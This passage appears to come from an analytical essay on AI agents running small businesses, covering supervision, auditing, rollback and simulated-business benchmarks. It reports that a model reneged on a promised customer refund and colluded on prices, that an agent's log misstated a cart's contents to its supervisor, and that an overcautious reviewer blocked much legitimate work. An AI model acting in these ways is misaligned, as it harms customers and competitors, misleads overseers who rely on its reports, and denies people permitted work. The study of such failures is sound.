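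*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model and 0.40 between those of different models. At these correlations, the formula for averaging forecasts implies that averaging ten copies reduces error about as much as averaging 1.4 independent forecasters, and averaging ten different models about as much as averaging 2.2. The models were small and answered questions about common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

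*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such results depend on how one defines independence. If some questions are harder than others, two models will tend to fail on the same ones even if they share no special weakness. Either way, an insurer would face many claims at once. But if a week is hard for everyone, human managers would struggle too, and replacing the AI wouldn't remove the risk.

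Shared judgments also affect workers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not be entirely due to error.

Wide deployment also makes rare faults easier to find. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 weeks of trading would appear about once every 190 years in a single shop, but about once a week across a provider's 10,000 shops. The provider must collect the reports and recognise their common cause, which took Anthropic weeks in 2025. It can then correct the fault for every shop, but the correction also changes the system. One of the three faults of August 2025 came to light when Anthropic released code to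 fix a rounding problem and removed a workaround that had been hiding a deeper bug.

### When the assumption of stability is good enough

Last month's tests are a reasonable guide to next month's performance if the owner controls when the software changes. The owner needs to keep one version of the model and harness, and test any replacement on the same cases before switching. An owner who runs a copy of the weights on private servers has the most control, but must maintain those servers and may have to do without the newest models. Faults in the provider's software can still affect a rented model, so the owner should regularly rerun a set of cases with known answers.

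The agent's use of its own notes also needs limits. Before each decision, the agent can read the cash balance, prices and stock from the shop's records instead of relying on what it wrote last month. The harness can also reinsert the owner's rules after every summary. Errors in the records, such as a wrong stock count, would remain.

The work must also stay within the range that the tests covered. Reordering familiar goods from known suppliers can meet this condition if the harness sends any order with an unusual price or quantity to a person for review. Negotiating with customers is much less suitable, because they can keep trying new approaches until one works.

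Conditions need to stay the same only for longer than the owner takes to notice a change and respond, not for a whole year. If that takes three weeks and the agent can lose at most $500 a week, a change can cost the business up to $1,500. But if the agent can sign a five-year lease in the first week, the same delay could ruin the business.

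## Whether supervisors catch errors in time

An owner who checks on the shop every day can still miss a mistake for weeks. Suppose an agent orders 200 candles for $600. The supplier's website freezes before it shows a confirmation, so the agent places the order again, and the supplier accepts both. This mistake can be corrected only if it leaves a trace, someone or something reads the trace and judges it correctly, and the effect can still be undone.

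The duplicated order leaves a clear trace, because the supplier sends two confirmations. (A forgotten order would leave none, and a supervisor could notice it only by comparing the order list with what the shop needed.) If the confirmations go to a mailbox that only the agent reads, the owner may not learn of the mistake until the second delivery arrives. An owner who sees both might assume that the agent is stocking up for Christmas. The supplier may cancel an order free of charge until the candles ship, but charge for a return afterwards.

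Suppose 95% of such mistakes leave a trace. Someone reads 80% of those traces and recognises the mistake in 80% of the ones they read, and the shop can still undo the effect of 70% of the mistakes recognised. The shop then corrects only 43% of these mistakes (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7). Reading every trace would raise that to 53%. Reading traces sooner could help more, because it would also give the shop a better chance of cancelling in time.

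### What delay costs

The average number of uncorrected errors equals the number of new errors per day multiplied by the average number of days it takes to find and correct one. Queueing theorists call this Little's law. If an agent running a shop makes one error every five days and each lasts 10 days, an average of two will be uncorrected at any time. If each uncorrected error costs $50 a day, perhaps because a popular product is out of stock, the shop loses an average of $100 a day.

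A weekly review that finds every error would cut the average delay to 3.5 days, and a daily review would cut it to half a day. The table is based on the assumptions that a reviewer earns $30 an hour, a weekly review takes two hours, and a daily review takes one hour.

| Review | Average delay | Errors open | Loss per day | Wages per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 2 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
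| Weekly | 3.5 days | 0.7 | $35 | $9 | $44 |
| Daily | 0.5 days | 0.1 | $5 | $30 | $35 |

Most of the gain comes from the weekly review. Moving to a daily one saves another $30 in losses but adds $21 in wages.

These results assume that the reviewer notices every error. If each weekly review misses half of the open errors, the average delay is 10.5 days, slightly longer than the table's figure for no review. A daily review with the same miss rate would still cut the delay to 1.5 days. Both figures assume that each review has an independent chance of finding an error. If the reviewer shares the agent's mistaken belief, more frequent reviews won't help.

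Frequent review also helps little when signs of an error appear late, as in MerchantBench, where the agent has to wait for the outcome of an order. If an error can't show up for six days, the total cost is $104 a day with weekly review and $95 with daily review, compared with $100 with no review. The calculation covers only losses that grow with time. If the agent pays $5,000 to the wrong account and the bank can't recover it, finding the mistake the same afternoon can only prevent a repeat.

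### People watching a machine that is usually right

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors who must step in when the machine fails, but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research on automation complacency, which found that people tend to monitor reliable automation less closely. They may also lose track of what the system is doing and defer to its recommendations when they should look for evidence themselves.

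Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some did only general reviews that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

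A duplicated order can go unnoticed, like a silent defect, because each order looks correct by itself. The owner is more likely to notice an order that the supplier rejects, although a rejected order may do less harm.

One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking AI less once it had done well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some interviewees didn't realise they had stopped paying attention until something went visibly wrong. Checking less can still be a sensible use of time when little is at stake.

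*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company supervised it on several tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed pizza orders and in ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the incorrect pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

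The agent's account of its work may repeat its mistake, so a supervisor who reads that account may not catch the error. For the candles, the supplier's list of orders is better evidence than the agent's notes, which may wrongly record the first attempt as a failure.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, then tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants.

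Errors were common in both studies. If an agent running a shop took 100 actions a day and made one error every five days on average, a supervisor who checked everything would see 499 correct actions for each wrong one, so staying alert would probably be harder than in the studies.

Reviewers can catch fewer errors when they have more actions to check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as requests for approval pile up, and finds that the safest policy sends them only some of an agent's actions. For example, suppose 20 of 2,000 actions are wrong. A tired reviewer who checks all 2,000 and recognises 40% of the errors catches eight. If a program selects the 200 riskiest actions, which include 15 of the errors, a fresh reviewer who recognises 90% catches 13 or 14. The paper's results come from a model, not a study of human reviewers, and the best number to send depends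 on how quickly people tire and how well the program picks out risky actions.

An owner can measure a reviewer's attention by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20, the true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 46% and 88%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the harness has to stop them from taking effect. The paper also suggests dividing long periods of supervision into shifts and choosing supervisors who don't benefit from approving the agent's work.

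### How people supervise agents at work

Most companies that used agents in 2025 gave them little autonomy. Between July and October of that year, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of agents in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In a separate set of 20 case studies, 16 agents followed a sequence of tasks people had set in advance.

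At Anthropic, at least, programmers have since given agents more freedom. Between February and August 2025, the longest unbroken series of tool calls in an employee's Claude Code session rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average (Anthropic, 2025). *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that employees' interventions then fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision.

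Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, among Claude Code users generally, each instruction led to an average of about ten actions between October 2025 and April 2026, and sometimes to more than 100. These surveys count different things, so their results can't be combined into a single trend.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of interruptions how many errors users missed. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing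 technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, though the share was 67% for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, often without seeing the rest of the system. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an old version of a file. A shop agent routinely sends orders and messages, so a larger share of its actions would probably be hard to reverse.

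The short leads of 2025 might still be workable in a small shop. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 20 tool calls a day in MerchantBench, so a person who stepped in after every ten would do so about twice a day. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent can do in ten calls.

### Automatic audits

Software can read every trace because it doesn't get bored. Ma and colleagues use an auditor to check each subtask. It receives the subtask's goal, the limits on the executor (the agent doing the work), and the executor's report, but not the executor's reasoning. It then inspects the files or programs directly. If the auditor changes anything relevant, the harness records a violation, and the auditor's report can't count as proof that the work is complete.

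Besides the large gain on WeaveBench, the system raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2%. Auditing also helped a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, whose success rate on a small set of desktop tasks rose from 20.0% to 34.3%, though it still failed most of them.

An auditor that inspected the supplier's account would find two candle orders where the subtask called for one. But if the agent had misread the stock count and set a subtask to buy 400 candles, the auditor would confirm that it had bought 400 and miss the mistake, unless the auditor also had to check the shelf.

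Wang and colleagues studied 95 failures and judged that an independent checker reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 70 of them, and that human review could have caught 31. They based these judgments on records of the runs and did not rerun the tasks with a checker in place.

An overcautious checker can do harm. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that reviewed every proposed action and blocked those it considered unsafe. With the reviewer, GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering assignments fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while a smaller version of GPT-5.4 did about as well as without it. The reviewer was looking for dangerous actions rather than ordinary mistakes, but a shop could have the same problem if its checker blocked so many good stock orders that the shelves went empty.

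### Going back to an earlier state

An error that a checker finds late may be difficult to correct step by step. AgentRewind, a system from Zhuang and colleagues, lets an agent return to an earlier point instead. It saves the agent's context and workspace files before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose one of these saved points and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the context and files, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

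GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the assignments with this system, compared with 78.0% when it started over after each failure with notes on earlier attempts. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and had the agent try again from the same point. It recovered in 30% of cases when it could go back and in 8% when it could only carry on.

Whenever these agents submitted unfinished work, a program identified the requirement they had failed to meet. An agent running a shop would lack this help. Restoring an agent also does little good if its plan was wrong from the start. This is partly why restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

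When one version restored the agent's context but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when the agent carried on without being restored. This is the most relevant result for a shop, because an agent restored to Tuesday morning would have a similar problem if it were already Thursday for its suppliers, customers and bank.

### Why a payment can go out twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier state changes only what the software controls. It doesn't reverse a payment in the bank's records or remove an email from someone else's mailbox. Zhuang and colleagues state that their system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. To correct those errors, the shop has to take a new action, such as cancelling the order or asking for a refund, and the other party may refuse.

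Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause errors, because the agent may repeat something it has already done. Suppose it pays an invoice at 10:05, gets stuck on another job at 10:20, and goes back to its state at 10:00. Its context no longer contains the payment, so it may pay again. AgentRewind avoids repeating actions from before the restored point by reading their results from its log. For actions after that point, such as this payment, the agent depends on the note it wrote before going back, which may not mention them.

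Conventional software protects against such repeats by attaching a unique label to each request. If the first reply gets lost and the software sends the request again with the same label, the bank recognises it and doesn't pay twice. Wang and colleagues explain that this protection can fail with an agent because the model rewrites the request each time. It might change the description from "candles, June" to "June candle order". If the software derives the label from the wording, the second request gets a different label and the bank treats it as a separate payment.

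A harness can prevent this by basing the label on the invoice number and keeping a list of completed payments that restoration doesn't erase. The duplicated candle order is harder to prevent because it has no invoice number yet and the supplier's website may not accept labels, so the agent should check the supplier's order list before trying again.

### Limits, approvals and matching accounts

Shops used spending limits to contain mistakes long before they had AI agents, and a limit works even if nobody notices the error. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the bank would reject the second $600 candle order if the agent placed both on the same day. It would accept the order the next morning, though, and a limit low enough to stop most mistakes might also stop the shop from buying its Christmas stock.

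Requiring approval for orders above a certain amount directs the owner's attention to the largest risks. If five of a shop's 50 monthly orders account for 60% of its spending, the owner can check most of that money by reading a tenth of the orders. But two $600 orders to the same supplier would both pass under a $1,000 threshold, so the harness should add up recent orders to each supplier and apply the threshold to the total.

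Reconciliation means comparing independent records to find differences. A bookkeeper can match each invoice to an order and a delivery, and each bank payment to an invoice. This would expose a second payment for the same invoice, but not a duplicate order that has its own delivery and invoice. To catch duplicate orders, a program could flag any repeat order for the same product within a week and hold it for a few hours before sending it. Someone would have to review the flagged orders, since some would be legitimate.

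Companies already restrict agents in comparable ways. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that reports software faults but can't change the system, and others whose changes must pass fixed checks in a test environment before they take effect. Agents that deal with customers often need a person's approval at critical steps. But for some tasks, even a careful reviewer has to wait for evidence of a mistake. The developers of one agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay for the patient.

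### When supervision costs as much as managing

Enough supervision cancels the saving from using an AI agent instead of a human manager. Suppose a human manager costs $200 a day, the agent costs $20, and a supervisor earns $30 an hour. If the agent makes 120 decisions a day and the supervisor spends one minute on each, supervision costs $60 and the shop saves $120. At three minutes each, the shop saves nothing. The supervisor could instead spend ten minutes on each of the 12 riskiest decisions, which also costs $60 but leaves 108 unchecked. A full comparison would also add the losses from errors the supervisor misses to the agent's cost, and subtract the losses from errors a human manager would have made.

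In some jobs, people can check an agent's work and still save time. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that agents that took minutes to do a task were still about ten times faster than people, even though experts commonly checked the results. But the study covered only agents in regular or pilot use, so it would have missed projects that companies abandoned because checking took too long. Most of the agents also had narrower jobs than running a shop.

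Supervision takes little time when checking a decision is much quicker than making it. An owner needs only a minute to compare a candle order with the stock on the shelf. But to check a recommendation to dismiss a shop assistant, the owner would have to speak to the assistant, look into the complaints and consider the alternatives, which is most of the work of making the decision.

The shop also can't save much by hiring a supervisor who doesn't know the trade. When a Claude Code session ran into trouble, people Anthropic rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Bainbridge's argument implies that an owner who has left all the ordering to an agent for a year may also have lost some of that expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests alternating between working with and without AI. An owner could place the orders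 personally one week a month, but those hours would also reduce the saving.

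## Results from simulated businesses

In most simulated businesses nobody supervises the agent, so a mistake remains until the agent corrects it or the run ends. The results show how well current models manage alone, and the run logs show some of the reasons they fail.

### Vending machines

The first well-known trial was *Vending-Bench*, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025. An agent ran one simulated vending machine over about 2,000 messages. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, and every model had some runs that went wrong because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also mentions invented facts and legal threats among these failures.

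Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the agent's context filled up, so running out of context doesn't seem to explain them. The loops resemble the failures LeCun predicts, because an agent that had gone wrong rarely got back to work. But these results come from models of early 2025, which are a poor guide to today's models.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its average final bank balance over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In their comparison with CEO-BENCH, Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, turned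 $500 into about $5,700 on average. Its average balance rose fairly steadily once it had found suppliers and products that worked, though an average over five runs can hide a run that broke down.

People often compare these scores with $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn. That estimate is weaker evidence of what is achievable than a score from a person or program that has played through the simulated year.

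Some of the profit came from bad conduct. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". In a version of the simulation with competing machines, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in that contest, at $11,182. The agents pursued profit competently enough, but an owner who received complaints about this conduct might still consider them bad managers.

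The scores are also less reliable because a language model plays the suppliers. Chen and colleagues point out that the model can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would accept.

### A software company for 500 days

CEO-BENCH, the simulated software company, uses fixed rules for almost everything in its market and requires an agent to spend heavily before any money comes back. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and only three models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. The table shows seven of the models and the fixed program that served as a baseline.

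| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $43,598 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | none |
| Fixed program | none reported | $15.8 million |

Judging from the survival times that Chen and colleagues report, the bankruptcies came around day 196 on average. The four models that failed every time lasted 116 days on average. Claude Fable 5's one bankruptcy came around day 385, so an agent can keep this company going for more than a year and still bankrupt it.

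Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but each lost at least 63% of its stake even in its best run. GPT-5.5's cash reached $6.58 million partway through one run, but none of its runs ended with a profit.

The fixed program had two advantages over the models. Its designers tried 24 settings in the same simulated world the models faced, with the same random seed, and kept the best one. The program also chose advertising channels using the simulator's own table of how well each one worked, while the models had to infer this from sales records. Its $15.8 million shows that a steady policy could succeed in this market, but not that anyone could have found that policy in advance.

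Each week, the agent had to forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, the three weaker models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, made much larger errors than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These errors came too early to be the product of months of accumulated mistakes. Over their runs, the weaker models also put less than 20% of their advertising money for a typical customer group into the best channel, which is worse than choosing at random.

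The most successful runs followed very different strategies. Claude Opus 4.8 won many customers early but had lost them all by the middle of the run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Claude Fable 5 was still serving a smaller group of customers in the final week. The score counts only cash, so a company with no customers can still score well if it has kept its cash.

### A shorter run and a market without a competitor

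Chen and colleagues changed the simulation in two ways that help separate the effect of its length from other difficulties. One was a 50-day version, in which every model they tested lost money. They conclude that most models are weak even at short-term goals. If a profit was possible in 50 days, poor decisions must explain the losses better than length does, because the agents had only a tenth of the usual time to accumulate errors.

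Making money in 50 days may not have been possible, though. Claude Fable 5's best 500-day run had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30, after spending on advertising, development and capacity, before it grew to $12.6 million. A company built this way could easily look like a failure on day 50. The agents in the short version knew when it would end and could have spent less, but a company that spends little attracts few customers. Running several fixed programs over the same 50 days would show whether a simple policy could make money.

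The second test changed the competitor, whose improvements make customers more demanding over time. Some of these improvements follow a preset schedule. Others respond to the agent's progress and raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the quality the agent has added, so a 10-point improvement to the agent's product could raise expectations by 2 to 5 points. The agent therefore has to keep spending to stay ahead.

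The company generally did better when Chen and colleagues weakened its competitor, and much better when they removed it. The run still lasted 500 days, so its length alone can't explain the poor results under normal conditions. A changing market made the same job much harder, which supports the view that a system's reliability depends on stable surroundings.

The test can't show whether the agent made fewer mistakes without a competitor, because an easier market brings in more money and a company can then survive the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues also ran this test only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model might depend less on having no competitor.

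### Agents that gradually stop acting

In MerchantBench, the simulated online shop, Qwen3.7-Max in the richer harness was the best combination of model and harness, ending with 27.3% of the human average. That gap is large, even though the human average is uncertain. Shi and colleagues ran each combination three times, but each of the three people played only once, over five days.

One cause may be that many agents gradually stopped managing. For every 30-day period, Shi and colleagues calculated the share of turns in which the agent used at least one shop tool, and they took the lowest share in the year as a measure of sustained activity. All three people scored 100%. The 16 combinations of model and harness ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%, and ten fell below 50%.

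In the simpler harness, Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68% of turns in an early quarter of the year but only 23% later. Checks for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, while it did little to find new products, change prices or replace weak listings.

Inactivity doesn't always ruin a shop. The same model earned the most of any combination in the richer harness, where its activity score was only 22.2%. Across the 16 combinations, agents that used more tools generally finished with more money, but this doesn't prove that activity raised earnings, because an agent may also do less when its shop is already failing and it sees few useful options.

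The agents' main problem was that they sold too little. The best combination made a profit of about 29 yuan per order, compared with about 23 for the human players, but the humans handled 9,442 orders on average, nearly five times as many. The humans also stocked more expensive products as their cash grew. The average purchase price of their listed products rose from 43–53 yuan in the first three months to 59–91 yuan in the last three, while GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 kept theirs fairly flat all year.

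The people also matched their products to the seasons better. In June, the average product in their shops was in greater demand than 56% of the catalogue, and by December and January the figure was above 80%. Claude Opus 4.8 also chose products better in later months, but it made little use of this improvement because its average range shrank from 37 products to 12.

MerchantBench also has a fixed program, which drops any product that hasn't sold for a week or has a supplier problem and picks replacements using keywords from the daily market report. It finished with 24,480 yuan on average, and ten of the 16 combinations did better. The models therefore look stronger here than in CEO-BENCH, but part of the difference may be that this program follows one simple routine, while CEO-BENCH's program was the best one found in a search.

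### Suppliers that cheat

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes suppliers that can cheat and bargain. Those in MerchantBench do neither, though they may run late or raise their prices. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan, runs up to four online shops for a year and can buy from 576 suppliers, about a quarter of them fraudulent. Formulas set the suppliers' prices and determine whether they accept an offer, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. The researchers, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team, ran 18 models five times each.

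| Model | Average final assets (yuan) | Share of purchasing money paid to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416,000 | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money about 14 times but came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. When it approached a fraudulent supplier, it placed an order 31.7% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. It could afford these losses because the scams were rarely ruinous. Some fraudulent suppliers charged inflated prices that were still within the range honest suppliers charged, and others delivered most of the goods. The fraud ranking is uncertain, because for 15 of the 18 models the standard deviation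 between runs was larger than the average share lost to fraud.

Agents often bought from the same fraudulent supplier more than once. Of their 1,141 agreements with such suppliers, 943 involved a product that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. An agent can identify who supplied a bad batch only by tracing it with a tool. If it doesn't, the loss appears only as a lower balance.

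Ten runs ended in bankruptcy, four with Qwen3.5-Plus and two each with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rules make cash easy to mismanage. Money from a sale arrives in an online wallet after nine days, and the agent must then transfer it to the bank. The run ends if the bank account is overdrawn for ten mornings in a row. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before they had received any revenue. In one Qwen3.5-Plus run, the agent filled four shops with stock in January, never sold enough of it, and went bankrupt in May.

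Across all 90 runs, the bank account was overdrawn on 177 mornings. On 66 of them, the agent could have avoided the overdraft simply by transferring money it already had in the wallet.

A year of experience didn't generally make the agents better buyers. Fan and colleagues compared each repeat order with the lowest price the agent had already paid the same honest supplier for the same product. An agent that pays 10, 11 and then 12 yuan overpays on the second and third orders, while one that pays the same prices in reverse never overpays. Fan and colleagues then compared the actual overpayment with what the same prices would produce in a random order. For 15 of the 18 models, the actual order was clearly worse, so prices tended to drift upward or stay above an early bargain. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did clearly better than a random order. Alibaba makes both that model and the benchmark, so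 an independent repeat would be useful.

The agents could store up to 20 notes outside their context, but only 2.1% of their tool calls involved notes. They also repeated 746 of their 2,180 catalogue and supplier searches. The repeated searches took only about 83 simulated minutes per run, in a working year of 219,000 minutes. Forgetting a supplier's best price or a bad batch probably did far more harm than repeating a search.

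### Rules that agents wrote and ignored

YC-Bench gives an agent a startup with $200,000 and eight employees to run for a simulated year. The agent accepts clients' jobs and assigns employees to them. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent can read only its last 20 turns and a file of notes it writes.

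He et al. ran 12 models three times each. On average, five made a profit, and three of those (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) finished with more than $1 million. These three used their notes much more than most of the others and accepted far fewer dishonest jobs. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes didn't list any clients to avoid.

Agents sometimes wrote good notes and then failed to follow them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether a job could meet its deadline, along with a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. Grok 4.20 recorded that it was running out of money, and later took a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, once accepted a job from a client it had decided to avoid.

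Keeping more of the history in context didn't reliably help either. He et al. tested four models with their last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns in context. Three did best with 30 turns and one with 20. Together with the breakdowns in Vending-Bench, this suggests that a larger context won't by itself prevent such failures.

### Errors carried forward in the books

*AccountingBench* (2025), from the company Penrose, provides more direct evidence on whether errors accumulate. Chen and colleagues describe it as a test in which agents close the monthly books of a real software company. Closing the books means recording the month's transactions and checking the accounts against outside records, such as bank statements. One month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected error carries over. Penrose reported that the strongest models stayed close to an accountant's figures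 in the first months but drifted from them later in the year.

Bookkeeping errors can add up in different ways. Suppose an agent records a $2,000 customer payment twice in January. If nobody corrects this, every later balance is $2,000 too high, but the error doesn't grow. If the agent instead puts a $500 subscription in the wrong account every month, $6,000 is in the wrong account by December, though the earlier mistakes don't cause the later ones.

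The duplicated payment would compound in the strict sense if the agent invented an entry to hide a mismatch between the January accounts and the bank statement. In February the agent would have two false entries to work around, and a later check might compare new figures with the invented entry.

All three patterns make the books less accurate than an accountant's, but they need different remedies. An owner can fix the duplicated payment with one correction. To stop the repeated error, the owner has to change the agent's instructions and then correct each affected month. If the agent has started inventing entries, the owner has to find the first false one and recheck everything after it. To establish compounding, someone has to examine whether earlier errors led to the new ones, because a chart of the total error can't show this.

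### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these trials fall into five rough groups, though one run can belong to several.

| Kind of failure | Example | How it affects later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error | Claude Opus 4.8's false belief about weak products in MerchantBench | The agent keeps acting on the belief as its range shrinks |
| Inactivity | Qwen3.7-Max's fall in active turns in MerchantBench | The agent misses opportunities, but doesn't necessarily make new mistakes |
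| Bad strategy | Poor choice of advertising channels in CEO-BENCH | The same poor policy can lose money from the first weeks |
| Deception by others | Repeat orders from fraudulent suppliers in E-Commerce Bench | The loss recurs until the agent identifies the supplier |
| Lost records | Repeated searches in E-Commerce Bench | The agent repeats work or decides without facts it once had |

The groups are useful because the same poor result may need a different remedy for each group. A harness could prompt an inactive agent with a list of neglected decisions. It could also keep a permanent record of each supplier's refunds, which would help with fraud and lost records. Neither measure would do much for an agent that misunderstands what its customers want.

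Causes of failure are sometimes hard to tell apart. Kimi K2.6's early surrender in MerchantBench looks like inactivity, but it began with the false conclusion that the shop couldn't recover. An agent that buys twice from a dishonest seller may have lost the record of the first order, or may have had it and failed to investigate. The final balance doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### How much of the evidence concerns compounding

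Little of the evidence concerns compounding in the strict sense, where each error makes the next more likely. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8's false belief, which lasted for most of a year. Even there, the records Shi and colleagues describe show one error leading to many bad decisions, but don't establish that those decisions made further errors more likely.

The shop rating in MerchantBench could make errors compound, since it affects demand for every product. If one ignores the gradual fading of old orders, the rating is

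R = (20 × 4.0 + sum of weight × score) / (20 + sum of weights)

A normal order has a score of 4.5 and a weight of 1, and a bad review has a score of 1 and a weight of 2. One bad review lowers a new shop's rating from 4.0 to 3.73. A shop loses 20% of its demand if its rating falls below 3.8, and 65% if it falls below 3.3.

But a shop can recover quickly. Three normal orders after that bad review would raise the rating to 3.82 and restore full demand, and the influence of old orders halves every 30 days. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and harness, the average rating over the year was high enough for full demand. Ratings may still have been too low in some weeks, but a spiral of falling ratings probably doesn't explain why the agents earned so much less than people.

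When a business reinvests its profits, a steady difference in skill can look like compounding error. If the shops in MerchantBench grew at a steady rate, their final totals imply growth of about 43% a month for the people and 28% for the best combination. An agent that was slightly too cautious every month could end the year just as far behind, even if none of its mistakes led to another.

E-Commerce Bench offers some evidence of decline over time. Sixteen of the 18 models bargained less successfully in the second half of a run than in the first, and for 17, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year. Fan and colleagues suggest that lost context, little use of notes and an inability to learn from experience could explain the lack of progress in bargaining, but they can't tell which is responsible. They found only partial support for a late-year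 collapse. Growth slowed after the first quarter and didn't recover, but the last part of the year was flat.

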